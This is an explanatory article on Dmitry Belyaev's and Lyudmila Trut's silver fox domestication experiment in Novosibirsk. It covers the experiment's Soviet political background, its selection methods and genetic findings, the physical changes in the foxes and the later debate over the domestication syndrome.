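# Dmitry Belyaev's silver fox domestication experiment in Novosibirsk: history and results

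## Belyaev's hypothesis and Soviet genetics under Lysenko

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark-coated form of the red fox (*Vulpes vulpes*) farmed for fur, selecting them only for how calmly or warmly they responded to people. He worked at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia, and wanted to learn how wild animals had become domesticated. Lyudmila Trut, whom he hired straight from university, ran the experiment from the start and led it for decades after his death in 1985. She died in 2024, aged ninety.

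The experiment became famous because the foxes changed quickly, and in ways the breeders had not selected for. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that by the sixth generation some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. A few generations later some foxes had white patches in their coats, and floppy ears and curled tails followed. In Undark's *The Fox in the Time Machine*, the American biologist Lee Dugatkin writes that no other study has taught us more about domestication. Biologists still dispute what caused the physical changes.

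Taming accustoms an individual animal to people during its lifetime and changes nothing that its offspring inherit. Domestication is an inherited change in a population over generations of living with people or depending on them, though definitions vary. Breeders contribute to this change through artificial selection, in which they choose which animals reproduce and so which inherited traits become common. Belyaev's team did not train the foxes, because training would have shown only that foxes can be tamed. In this experiment, "tameness" means a fox's score in a standard test of its response to a person.

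### What Belyaev proposed

While looking for a general theory of heredity, Charles Darwin noticed that domestic mammals have a set of heritable traits that their wild ancestors lack, now called the domestication syndrome (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2014, *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*). Trut's list of the traits that interested Belyaev includes dwarf and giant breeds, white patches, wavy hair, curled or shortened tails, floppy ears and the loss of a fixed breeding season. People kept horses for riding, pigs for food and dogs for guarding the house, and floppy ears have no obvious use for any of these purposes.

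Belyaev knew fur farming well, and the breeding season bothered him in particular. A hungry stray dog can bear two litters a year, while a vixen on a well-run farm bears one, in spring. Science First Hand's *Selection of the Best Friend*, an article based on Trut's recollections, gives this comparison as one of the questions from which he started. His answer runs in four steps:

1. Domestic mammals of very different kinds share these traits, so one common cause is likelier than many separate ones.
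2. Whatever people wanted an animal for, it first had to tolerate them. Tolerance of people is therefore the one quality that every early domesticate needed.
3. Fear and aggression depend on a balance of hormones and neurotransmitters (the chemicals by which nerve cells signal to one another), and the genes that control this balance also steer the growth of the embryo and the young animal.
4. Mammals have much of this machinery in common. Selection on tameness alone should therefore shift development in similar ways in different species, and bring the other traits with it.

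The hypothesis depends mostly on the third step, which assumes pleiotropy, meaning that one gene affects several traits. Linkage could produce the same result. Genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selection on a gene for behaviour could also spread an unrelated neighbour that affects, say, the coat. Trut and her colleagues have left both possibilities open. But genes that are close together in foxes need not be close together in pigs, so linkage explains a change in one line of foxes better than it explains a resemblance among all domestic mammals, which Belyaev needed pleiotropy to explain.

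Belyaev's hypothesis also depended on two facts about the animals. First, tameness had to be heritable, meaning that genetic differences accounted for some of the variation in tameness within a population. If foxes differed in tameness only because of how people had handled them, breeding from the calmest would achieve nothing. Trut put the genetic share of the variation at about 35 percent for the foxes' defensive response to an experimenter, which is enough for a breeder to work with. Second, domestication had to impose strong selection. Trut cited wild animals that the group had brought into captivity. Of 50 river otters, only eight, all of them weakly defensive, contributed to the next generation. That is strong selection, but the count cannot separate tolerance of people from the ability to live and breed in a cage.

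Belyaev called the process "destabilizing selection". He set it out in an invited lecture at the International Congress of Genetics in Moscow in 1978, published as Belyaev (1979), *Destabilizing selection as a factor in domestication*. The term contrasts with stabilizing selection, which is usual in nature and in which animals that depart from a workable norm leave fewer offspring. Over a long time, this makes development reliable, so foxes turn out much alike. Belyaev argued that selection on behaviour affects the regulating genes themselves, which makes development somewhat less reliable and reveals hidden variation. In 1982 he and Trut compared domestication to a natural catastrophe and wrote that it brings "dormant genes" back into use.

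Belyaev's hypothesis contains two claims. The first is that genes for tameness also affect the body. The second, much bolder, is that selection on behaviour activates silent genes and speeds up the appearance of new forms. Floppy ears in the foxes could support the first claim without being evidence for the second.

### What would have counted against it

Under Belyaev's hypothesis, the ears, coats and breeding seasons of foxes selected for tameness should come to differ from those of farm foxes not bred for behaviour, and these differences should accompany tameness. The plainest failure would have been a line of foxes that grew no tamer. A more interesting one would have been foxes that grew steadily tamer without these other traits changing.

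Belyaev's hypothesis would also have been weaker if the same traits had become just as common in foxes bred equally hard for something other than tameness. The institute's aggressive line, bred in parallel for hostile responses to people, allows such a comparison. But on the looser version of destabilizing selection, any strong selection on behaviour upsets development, so white patches in aggressive foxes would not count against the theory. This makes the theory harder to disprove, but it no longer explains why domestic animals in particular resemble one another.

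Chance is another possible explanation for traits such as white patches. Standing variation is the genetic differences already present in a population before selection begins. Genetic drift is a chance change in how common a gene variant is, and it is strongest in small populations. If a few founding foxes carried a variant for white patches, it could become common in a small breeding herd by chance, even if it had no connection to tameness.

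Trut considered two rival explanations of this general kind. The first was that inbreeding might have exposed hidden recessive variants, which show only in an animal that inherits two copies. She replied that outside matings had kept the inbreeding coefficient (the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor) between 0.02 and 0.07, and that some of the new traits were not recessive, so founders could not have carried them unseen. The second was that strong selection on any trait influenced by many genes may disrupt the animal's other traits. Trut objected that such disruptions should differ between populations, whereas domestic animals all seem to change in the same direction. This objection depends on Belyaev's first premise, and it would lose most of its force if the domestication syndrome turned out to be less uniform than Darwin's readers supposed.

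### Genetics as a forbidden subject

Belyaev worked on these ideas in the Soviet Union, where the government had turned against genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rose in the 1930s with Stalin's favour, denied that genes and chromosomes carry heredity and taught that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Stronghold in Siberia*, the memoir of a biologist who joined the Novosibirsk institute in 1958, summarises the doctrine and its consequences. Belyaev's experiment relied on the opposite view of heredity, since nobody trained the foxes and the results depended entirely on which animals were chosen as parents.

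In 1940 the authorities arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, with Stalin's personal support, Lysenko used a session of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences to defeat his remaining opponents. Most geneticists lost their jobs, universities stopped teaching genetics, and officials removed its textbooks from libraries and destroyed them.

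Belyaev was then 31 and ran the breeding department of Moscow's central laboratory for fur farming. He lost that post the same year because of his commitment to orthodox genetics. He stayed at the laboratory and continued his genetic research there during the 1950s, calling it animal physiology.

Stalin's death in 1953 weakened Lysenko without removing him. In 1955 a group of 297 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership in defence of biology, and in 1956 Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy. But Nikita Khrushchev, the new leader, faced a farming crisis and liked Lysenko's cheap remedies, and by 1957 he was supporting Lysenko openly. Time's *Genetics*, a 1965 report, describes how Khrushchev raised Lysenko "step by step" as his own power grew.

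In June of that same year the Academy of Sciences founded an institute of genetics. Its first director, Nikolai Dubinin, was one of Lysenko's main opponents. Drawing on the Academy's minutes, the historian Hiroshi Ichikawa argues in *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony* that the nuclear arms race was a major reason this was possible. Physicists needed to know how radiation affects living bodies and heredity, and Lysenko's biology was no help to them. Pyotr Kapitsa, later a Nobel laureate, told the Academy's leadership in March 1957 that biologists would decide a future war. The Academy's new Siberian Branch also had considerable independence from Moscow. The geneticist Vladimir Shumny, who later directed the institute, recalls in Chernaya (2012), *Lavrentyev and Genetics*, that the founders put "cytology", the study of cells, first in the name in the hope that the unfamiliar word would distract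 people from "genetics".

Dubinin recruited his staff from the various jobs they had held since the 1948 crackdown on genetics. One geneticist had been running a sheep-breeding farm in Tajikistan, another came from a music school, and Belyaev came from the fur laboratory.

### When the experiment began

Writers give 1952, 1958 or 1959 as the start of the experiment, and each date corresponds to a stage of the work. Dickey's *Making New Friends* (2017) and Distillations' *Gone to the Dogs* use 1952. In the early 1950s, while still employed in Moscow, Belyaev began to select foxes that tolerated people on a fur farm in Estonia. According to Distillations, this pilot started with about a dozen animals, and within three breeding seasons some of the pups were less consistently aggressive. In 1958 Dubinin invited Belyaev to Novosibirsk, where he set up a department of animal genetics and became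 deputy director. The systematic programme began in 1959 with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial farm in Estonia, and selection for tameness continued in every generation. Trut used 1959, which is the right date for the experiment that produced the published results.

The earlier work still matters for interpreting those results. Distillations reports that two foxes from the pilot's eighth generation, calm enough for Trut to pick up, joined the larger project along with several dozen others, so a few of the founders probably came from lines already selected for years. The others were not wild either, because people had farmed foxes since the beginning of the century, and Trut says the founders were tamer than their wild relatives. Popular accounts that describe Belyaev turning wild foxes into pets leave out those decades of farming.

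Trut came to the project through Moscow State University, where Belyaev had asked a professor of animal behaviour for reliable students. She and a classmate, Tamara Bondarenko, took the job, but Bondarenko found the conditions too hard and eventually went back to Moscow. Novosibirsk had no fox farm yet, so Belyaev arranged to keep the animals at Lesnoy, a large fur farm in the Altai region. Trut spent most of her time there until 1967. She was busiest in January and February, the coldest months, because she chose the breeding pairs then. According to Dickey, Belyaev had warned her that the work must not appear to concern genetics and that she should call it fox physiology.

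Much of what English-language readers know about these years comes from *How to Tame a Fox (and Build a Dog)* (2017), a history of the project by Trut, who led it, and Dugatkin, a sympathetic colleague. Dickey found the book charming but without enough critical distance, and complained that it has little about the foxes the institute bred for aggression. Trut is an excellent witness to daily life on the farm, but the book's account of what powerful men said to each other in 1959 needs checking against other sources.

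### The inspection and Khrushchev's visit

The programme began in the most dangerous year in the institute's history. In December 1958 *Pravda*, the party newspaper, attacked Dubinin. In January 1959 the party's Central Committee sent a commission to Novosibirsk, led by Mikhail Olshansky, a follower of Lysenko. *The Development of Genetics in the Novosibirsk Scientific Centre, 1957–1964* (Shalimov, 2010) reconstructs the campaign from party and Academy archives, and Ichikawa quotes the stenographic record of the commission's meeting with the Siberian Branch.

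Olshansky told the meeting that the institute stood on "methodologically incorrect" positions. Mikhail Lavrentyev, the mathematician who headed the Siberian Branch, asked him whether the institute's work on raising the sugar yield of beets was incorrect too. Another member of the commission complained that none of the institute's 112 staff was a militant supporter of Lysenko's school. The commission's closing speaker asked for quicker practical results, and Dubinin said with relief that not everyone shared Olshansky's wish to close the institute.

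Lavrentyev liked to tell a livelier version, which circulates in Novosibirsk. In it, a caller claiming to be from the Central Committee interrupted the meeting and took the institute's side, and the inspectors left without achieving anything. Lavrentyev once admitted that the caller was a colleague in the next room. Shumny, who passes on the story, says he does not know whether it happened, and Ichikawa's account of the record includes no telephone call.

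In June 1959 Khrushchev attacked Dubinin by name at a meeting of the Central Committee, and he later visited Novosibirsk. Some accounts date the visit to September, but Shalimov's date of October must be right, since Khrushchev was returning from Beijing after the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic of China on 1 October. As a result, Dubinin lost the directorship and the institute lost the building intended for it. Belyaev, his deputy, took over. Trut dates Belyaev's directorship from 1959, while the article based on her recollections says Dubinin stepped down in January 1960. The decision probably preceded the formalities.

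According to Dugatkin, Khrushchev's daughter Rada, a journalist with training in biology who was travelling with him, talked her father out of closing the institute altogether. Dugatkin concedes that nobody recorded what Khrushchev said to the administrators that day. Lavrentyev, in a memoir quoted by Chernaya, credits himself. He writes that he joined a delegation to Beijing in order to reach Khrushchev, asked him at the airfield for a seat on his plane, and won him round on the last leg of the flight. Chernaya's article does not mention Rada. Both accounts are recollections, and both could be true, though Shalimov warns that Lavrentyev's memoir softens the conflict in places. The archives establish only that Dubinin left and the institute remained open.

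Lysenko's influence outlasted the visit by five years. Veterans of the institute remember it as being close to closure throughout. Shalimov doubts that it was so close to closure for many years and considers 1959 the worst point, but he also rejects Lavrentyev's suggestion that the pressure ended with Dubinin's removal. In 1964 Belyaev and Trut published papers on the behaviour and fertility of their animals, so by then the work was hardly secret. Khrushchev fell from power that October. In November *Pravda*, which had opened the campaign against Dubinin six years earlier, printed an article by Belyaev on how to restore genetics in the Soviet Union, and in 1965 Lysenko's followers lost control of Soviet biology.

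## Breeding for tameness and for aggression

Trut's team tested pups and chose parents every year throughout the period of inspections. Trut puts the number of founders at 130, but geneticists who later worked with the institute give 198, chosen from several farms across the Soviet Union because they showed less fear and aggression than other farm foxes. The two figures may refer to different stages in assembling the herd.

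### Testing the pups and choosing the parents

A pup lives with its mother until it is six to eight weeks old, and then with its littermates. From three months it lives alone in a cage. Most foxes have only brief, timed contact with people. When the pup is a month old, an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it. The experimenter does this once with the pup in a cage and once with it loose in an enclosure with other pups, where it can approach either the person or another pup. The experimenters repeat the test every month until the pup is six or seven months old.

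Repeating the test matters because ordinary fox pups first show fear at about six weeks, and pups of the tame line at nine weeks or later. A test at one month therefore mostly measures how readily a pup approaches, and only the later tests can measure how frightened it becomes. Monthly hand-feeding also tames the pups slightly. Every pup in the line is fed this way, so the feeding can't explain why one scores higher than another, but it could exaggerate the difference between the line and farm foxes that hadn't been tested this way.

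At seven or eight months, when the foxes reach sexual maturity, the team gives each one a final class:

- **Class III** foxes flee from the experimenter, or bite when someone strokes or handles them.
- **Class II** foxes let people pet and handle them but show no friendliness.
- **Class I** foxes wag their tails and whine.
- **Class IE** foxes, the "domesticated elite", seek people out, whimper for attention, and sniff and lick the experimenters as dogs do.

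The team added Class IE in the sixth generation, when some foxes were tamer than the old top class described. The classes rank foxes only within the tame line. Even a Class III fox takes food from a person's hand, so Trut considers it tamer than the calmest ordinary farm fox.

Trut reports that in the years before 1999 the team typically bred from no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. Because a male can father several litters in a season while a vixen bears only one, a breeder needs fewer males and can select them much more strictly. The rates may have been different in the first decades.

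Four classes are enough for choosing parents, but tracing genes requires finer measurements, so later researchers filmed a longer test. According to the Institute for Genomic Biology at the University of Illinois, a handler spends one minute standing near the cage, one holding the door open, one reaching towards the fox and one staying nearby after closing the door. The tamest foxes are still eagerly trying to get the handler's attention in the last minute. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015) used films scored for 98 items of behaviour.

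### How fast the elite class grew

The first elite fox appeared in the fourth generation. The sixth generation had four among 213 foxes, or about 2 percent. Elite foxes made up 18 percent of pups by the tenth generation and 35 percent by the twentieth. In 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, Trut reported that 70 to 80 percent of the tame line was elite, and by generation 45 almost every fox in the line was.

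The 1999 figure for the elite share may be inflated. Lack of money had just forced the institute to cut the breeding herd to 100 animals, and if the staff kept the friendliest ones, the cull itself raised the share. The later figure still suggests that the trend was real.

Johnson and colleagues argue that the response in the first ten generations was so rapid that it must have drawn on standing variation. Useful new mutations are rare and would have taken a long time to appear in a population of this size. The founders probably already carried most of the variants for tameness, but each animal had only a few. By combining these variants, selection could produce a fox friendlier than any founder without new mutations.

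### Separating genes from upbringing

A vixen can affect her pups' behavior through her genes, the conditions in her womb, and the way she raises them, so a tame pup born to a tame mother is little evidence that tameness is genetic. In the early 1960s the team crossed foxes of different temperaments, gave newborn pups to foster mothers, and transplanted embryos between vixens that reacted differently to people. Fostering separates the effects of a pup's genes from those of its upbringing, but a calm or frightened vixen may already have affected the pup before birth, which the embryo transplants were meant to control for.

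Simpson (2020), in *Fear and Foxes*, describes swapping pups between the litters of tame and aggressive mothers. The pups grew up to behave like their genetic parents. The institute had no aggressive line until about 1970, so these swaps either took place after the work Trut dates to the early 1960s or used hostile foxes from the ordinary farm stock.

Trut's figure of 35 percent for the heritability of the defensive response came from these experiments, though her 1999 article does not give the number of litters or embryos behind it. The figure is compatible with Simpson's description of tameness as "highly heritable". The fostering result concerns the gap between two groups of foxes with very different temperaments, while the 35 percent concerns differences among foxes within a population. Upbringing, chance and scoring errors account for the rest of the differences within a population.

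### A worked illustration

Breeders have a short formula for how far one round of selection should move a population:

response per generation = selection intensity × heritability × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Selection intensity is the distance between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole generation, counted in standard deviations. If the scores follow the normal bell curve, the intensity depends only on the share of animals chosen. It is about 2.1 for the best 4 to 5 percent (the males) and 1.4 for the best 20 percent (the females). A pup gets half its genes from each parent, so the two average to 1.75. With Trut's estimate of heritability this gives

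1.75 × 0.35 × 1 standard deviation ≈ 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

At that rate, the average pup after three generations would outscore about 96 percent of the founding population.

The calculation assumes that tameness scores are normally distributed. It also assumes that parents pass on the whole 35 percent, although some genetic effects depend on combinations of variants that mating breaks up, and that variation stays constant, although strong selection tends to reduce it. The 35 percent figure is for the defensive response, not the full tameness score, and the selection rates come from the 1990s.

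The real foxes changed more slowly than the formula predicts. If Class IE contains every fox above a fixed point on a bell curve, the rise from 2 to 18 percent between the sixth and tenth generations is a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations per generation, half the predicted rate. The rise from 18 to 35 percent over the next ten generations is a shift of only about 0.05 per generation. These are rough estimates from a coarse scale, but the slowdown is too large to ignore. Declining genetic variation could explain some of it. Trut's team also mated the tame foxes with commercial farm foxes to limit inbreeding, which could have slowed the change by bringing back less tame variants. However, Johnson and colleagues, including Trut, describe the tame line as closed, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier account of these matings.

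### The aggressive line

Fur farms usually get rid of foxes that are too aggressive towards people. According to Johnson and colleagues, the institute began breeding such animals in 1970 to preserve their behaviour for research. Other accounts date the start to the late 1960s, with about 150 founders. The breeders scored each caged fox on how close a person could come before it turned hostile and how intense the hostility was. Science News' *Tamed fox shows domestication’s effects on the brain* describes the descendants crouching with flattened ears, growling, baring their teeth and lunging at anyone who approaches.

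The aggressive line has always been smaller and less isolated than the tame line. After its numbers fell in the early 1990s, the institute added about 70 farm foxes that nobody had selected for behaviour. By 2015 the aggressive line had about 150 breeding animals, compared with about 300 in the tame line.

The institute also keeps unselected farm foxes. If tame and aggressive foxes differ in some gene or part of the brain, either line could have changed, and only a comparison with unselected foxes can show which. The aggressive line is also needed, because comparing only tame and unselected foxes cannot separate tameness from the effects of strict selection in a small herd.

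Even so, the institute has only one tame line and one aggressive line, so genetic drift could still account for a difference between them. Several independent tame lines would show which changes recur, but would have required feeding several times as many foxes for sixty years.

### Genes that differ between the lines

In 2018 an international team of geneticists published the red fox genome, sequenced from a male with a tame father and an aggressive mother. They then sequenced ten foxes from each of the three populations, avoiding animals that shared parents or grandparents, and compared them in 9,151 overlapping windows of DNA. They looked for windows where one population had lost more genetic variation than expected from simulations of genetic drift, and for windows where two populations differed unusually strongly. Together, the two searches identified 103 regions.

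The tame and aggressive foxes differed sharply in 275 genomic windows, the tame and unselected foxes in 106, and the aggressive and unselected foxes in one. That last figure is weak evidence that breeding for aggression changed almost nothing, because breeding for tameness began about ten years earlier and the farm foxes added in the 1990s made the aggressive line more like the unselected population again. The aggressive line also had 19 regions with less genetic variety than drift would explain, compared with 30 in the tame line.

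A list of 103 regions containing 971 genes will include some that have nothing to do with behaviour. Better evidence came from crosses in which researchers had mated tame foxes with aggressive ones and then mated the offspring with each other, so that the second generation inherited new mixtures of the two lines' variants. If foxes in that generation with a particular stretch of DNA tend to be friendlier, that stretch probably contains something that affects behaviour. Thirty of the 103 regions overlapped with stretches that the crosses had already linked to behaviour, far more than chance would produce.

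One of the thirty regions contains *SorCS1*, a gene whose protein helps deliver receptors to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The team found one version of the gene in 61 percent of the tame line's copies and in none of the aggressive line's. Among the second-generation foxes, those with two copies of this version were the most likely to keep seeking attention after a person had stopped interacting with them. They scored significantly higher than foxes with two copies of one version common in the aggressive line, but not significantly higher than foxes with two copies of another. The whole stretch of chromosome explained less than 3 percent of the variation in this behaviour. Anna Kukekova, a geneticist on the project, told the Institute for Genomic Biology that "tameness isn't associated with a single gene".

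More surprisingly, the aggressive foxes had lost genetic variation in a region of the genome that is partly missing in people with Williams–Beuren syndrome. The syndrome often makes people unusually sociable, and the same region differs between dogs and wolves, so changes there seemed more likely in the tame foxes. Perhaps genes in the region can make animals either more or less sociable. The finding is tentative, though, because it comes from ten foxes in a single aggressive line.

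In most of the genetic regions that distinguish tame from aggressive foxes, neither line was close to losing its variation after about fifty generations of selection. Johnson and colleagues had also found considerable genetic diversity in both lines when they compared 20 foxes from each, with more in the aggressive line.

*Genomic responses to selection for tame/aggressive behaviors in the silver fox* (Wang, Pipes and colleagues, 2018) compared gene activity in the brains of 12 tame and 12 aggressive males. The two groups differed in the activity of 146 genes in the prefrontal cortex, which takes part in learning and planning, and 33 genes in the basal forebrain, which helps regulate arousal and attention. At the threshold used, about one in twenty of these differences would be expected to be a false positive. Some of the genes are involved in how nerve cells respond to serotonin and glutamate,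 two of the brain's chemical messengers.

This part of the work had no unselected foxes, so it can't show which line changed. An earlier comparison helps a little. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* (Lindberg, Björnerfeldt and colleagues, 2007) reports only small differences in brain gene activity between descendants of the tame line and unselected foxes kept in identical conditions. Unexpectedly, many of the genes that differed involve haem, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin and related proteins.

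Wang and colleagues also checked about 31,000 single-letter differences in the foxes' genes. Using the recorded pedigrees of both lines, they simulated how far chance alone would have shifted each one, and found 295 that differed between the lines by more than chance would explain. One lies in a gene for a glutamate receptor. About 70 percent of the tame line's copies carry the unusual letter, while the aggressive and unselected foxes tested had none, so in this case the tame line changed. *SorCS1* appeared again among the 295, although it was equally active in both lines, so aearch based only on gene activity would have missed it.

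The genes that differ in activity between tame and aggressive foxes also vary with the tissue studied. Simpson describes a comparison that found 346 such genes in the pituitary, a gland that helps control the stress response. A later study of the hypothalamus, just above the pituitary, found different candidates. This would be expected if many genes each contribute a little, but it also makes any single candidate hard to confirm.

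### Brains of the selected foxes

Domestic animals usually have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. In *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness and aggression*, Hecht, Kukekova and colleagues (2021) examined MRI scans of 30 male fox brains from the three populations and found no such reduction in the tame foxes. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, than the unselected foxes. The enlarged areas in the two lines overlapped substantially and included parts of the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, the hippocampus and the cerebellum.

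The tame and aggressive foxes both had more grey matter than the unselected foxes, in much the same places, so comparing only the two selected lines would have missed the increase. Extra grey matter alone also cannot explain friendliness, since the aggressive foxes had it too. Hecht and colleagues found one network, linking the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum, in which the pattern of variation separated the three populations in order from tame to aggressive. In another, linking the prefrontal cortex and the hypothalamus, the two selected lines resembled each other and differed from the unselected foxes.

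Harvard Gazette's *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution* (2021) gives the researchers' leading explanation, that rapid behavioural evolution may at first add grey matter, whatever the direction of the change, though they say they cannot be sure without further study. The contrast with other domestic animals is also indirect, because studies of dogs or sheep compare them with wild relatives, whereas Hecht's baseline was a farm fox whose ancestors had lived in cages for generations. If fox brains shrank when farming began, this comparison would not show it.

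A Cornell University team led by Eirene Markenscoff-Papadimitriou studied the foxes' ventromedial hypothalamus, a small area near the base of the brain. Their paper, with Jared Klein as first author, was published in *Current Biology* in November 2026. In mice, some neurons in this area carry a receptor for the hormone oestrogen, and switching them on with light can make a mouse attack another. The team sliced nine preserved fox brains and used a fluorescent label to find cells of this type. The tame foxes had fewer of them than the other animals, according to *Cornell study finds fewer aggression-linked neurons in tame foxes* (2026), a local news report.

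The nine brains came from three tame, three aggressive and three "wild" foxes. The "wild" foxes may be unselected farm foxes from the Russian colony, since scientists there helped the team obtain the brains. The comparison suggests that the tame line changed, but three animals per group is very few, and nobody has altered these neurons in a fox to see whether its behaviour changes. Having fewer of them might help make a fox tame, or the number might have fallen during selection without contributing to tameness.

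## Changes in the body that were not selected for

The breeders in Novosibirsk chose parents by behaviour alone, but the tame foxes' bodies changed too. According to Trut, the first visible change appeared between the eighth and tenth generations, when some foxes lost pigment in parts of the coat, sometimes leaving a white star on the face. Floppy ears and rolled tails came next. After 15 to 20 generations some foxes had shorter tails and legs, and others had underbites or overbites.

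Trut regarded these changes as by-products of selection for tameness. Her argument is weaker for floppy ears, the best-known trait, than for any of the others, and strongest for changes in hormones and early growth, which may help make a fox calm.

### Fear, hormones and breeding

Ordinary fox pups begin to respond to sounds 16 days after birth, and their eyes are fully open by day 18 or 19. Tame pups respond to sounds two days earlier and open their eyes a day earlier. They also become fearful later, which gives them at least three extra weeks to get used to people. Dogs also become fearful late, at 8 to 12 weeks depending on the breed.

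The delay in fear accompanies a delayed rise in corticosteroids, hormones that the adrenal glands release under stress. In foxes, corticosteroid levels rise sharply between two and four months of age and reach the adult level by eight months. Trut's group found that both fear and the hormone surge appeared later as selection progressed.

After 12 generations, the resting corticosteroid level of adult tame foxes was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by generations 28 to 30 it had halved again. Their adrenal glands also reacted less sharply to emotional stress, and their brains contained more serotonin, which is thought to restrain aggression. Selecting the calmest foxes almost inevitably selects for weak stress responses, so these results support the part of Belyaev's hypothesis that links behaviour to hormones, but they do not show that the hormones altered the foxes' ears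 or coats.

Reproduction changed less than Belyaev had hoped. According to Trut, tame foxes mature about a month earlier than other foxes and have on average one more pup per litter. Their mating season is longer, and some vixens mated in November and December or in April and May. A few mated twice in a year, which fur farmers had tried to achieve for decades. But in 40 years no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood, and Trut did not know why.

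### Following a pointing hand

Dogs are good at following human gestures, and the anthropologist Brian Hare wanted to know whether people had bred them for this skill or whether it was a side effect of tameness. He could test this on the foxes because nobody had selected them for reading gestures. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes the four experiments that Hare, Trut and others published in 2005.

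In one experiment, researchers compared 11 tame fox pups with 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old. An experimenter hid food in one of two bowls, then pointed and looked at that bowl. Over 18 trials each, the fox pups and the puppies both found the food more often than expected by chance, and did equally well. Without a gesture, the ten tame foxes tested could not find the food reliably, so they had probably not been following the smell. In another experiment, unselected foxes also used the gesture more often than expected by chance, but the tame foxes used it more.

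The team then gave 17 tame and 17 unselected foxes a choice of two toys after a person had touched one of them. The tame foxes tended to choose the toy the person had touched, but the unselected foxes did not. When an object rather than a hand moved the toy, the two groups did not differ significantly, and the unselected foxes followed the object more readily than they had followed the person.

Hare's group concluded that skill with gestures can arise as a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. The toy experiments suggest a more modest interpretation, that the unselected foxes could follow a cue but were put off by the human hand. If so, the tame foxes gained no new mental ability and were just calm enough to use one that foxes already had. This interpretation is consistent with *Wolves outperform dogs in following human social cues* (2008), which attributes some earlier failures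 by wolves to differences in the testing conditions and concludes that domestication is not a prerequisite for this kind of social skill.

### How common the new traits were

Trut wrote in 1999 that most of the new physical traits were still rare, appearing in anything from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand. She added that commercial farms had seen some of them too, but at least ten times less often. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, set out the frequencies:

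| Trait | Tame line | Unselected foxes | Tame line compared with unselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | 12 times as common |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | 9 times as common |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | 5 times as common |
| Floppy ears | 0.23% | 0.17% | 1.4 times as common |

Trut's figure of "ten times" is right for white patches and nearly right for tails, but far too high for floppy ears, which occurred at a rate of 23 per 10,000 foxes in the tame line and 17 per 10,000 in the unselected population. Even these rates may overstate how common the trait was. All foxes are born with floppy ears, and the researchers counted any pup whose ears were still down after three weeks, even if they later stood up.

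Curled tails are much more common, but they may not reflect a change in anatomy. Foxes let their tails hang when relaxed and raise them when excited, so a fox that is excited to see people may carry its tail high more often.

Reports conflict on other traits. Trut describes the tame foxes' snouts as shorter and wider than those of farmed foxes, and the males' skulls as more like the females'. Lord and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis by Trut's own group in which skull measurements did not distinguish the tame foxes. They also cite a 1975 paper by Belyaev and Trut as showing no increase in fertility, which is hard to reconcile with the extra pup per litter.

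### By-products of tameness?

Trut thought most of the novelties came from shifts in the timing of development. Floppy ears, for example, could be a feature of newborn pups that persists longer than usual. She had better evidence for white patches. Belyaev traced them to a gene he named *Star*, and Trut and Lyudmila Prasolova later found how it acts. The precursors of pigment cells normally begin moving to the skin around days 28 to 31 of embryonic development. In a fox with even one copy of *Star*, they reach certain areas about two days late. The delayed cells may die, which would leave the fur there white.

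In 2014 Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch proposed a mechanism that would link such changes to tameness. Early vertebrate embryos have a band of cells called the neural crest along the developing spinal cord. These cells spread through the body and help form pigment cells, much of the skull and face, the teeth and the inner part of the adrenal glands. An animal with slightly fewer of these cells, or with cells that moved more slowly, might grow up less fearful. A breeder who selected it for calmness would then unknowingly select for white patches and a shorter jaw as well.

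The *Star* gene fits the neural crest hypothesis, because pigment cells come from the neural crest. But a gene that delays pigment cells need not affect behaviour. The hypothesis also needs an indirect effect to explain the fall in the tame foxes' corticosteroids, because these hormones come from the outer part of the adrenal gland, which does not grow from the neural crest.

Geneticists have found signs of past selection on neural crest genes in dogs, cats, horses, camels and rabbits. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, reply that neural crest cells contribute to so many parts of the body that almost any large change in an animal's way of life would affect some of them. Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues (2025), in *WBSCR Locus*, are more favourable to the neural crest explanation, citing a comparison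 of 15 pairs of domestic and wild species in which genes controlling the neural crest varied more in the domestic ones, but they see no consensus on the genetic basis of domestication.

### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

Lord and colleagues questioned whether the experiment had produced these changes at all. They traced the Russian farm foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton bred foxes in the 1880s. Earlier attempts had failed because most captive foxes would not mate and the females often ate their young. Dalton and Oulton gave theirs large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. By 1913 a breeding pair cost 30,000 Canadian dollars. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the trade, supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia.

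The island's breeders deliberately selected for white spotting and other unusual coat patterns, and they noticed that crossing two white-marked foxes sometimes produced animals that held their heads askew. Belyaev later described the same defect in his own foxes, which suggests that the same gene was responsible. Some of the island's foxes had floppy ears even as adults, and photographs from 1922 show unusually friendly ones. Frank reported that year that a vixen had bred twice in one season after losing her first litter.

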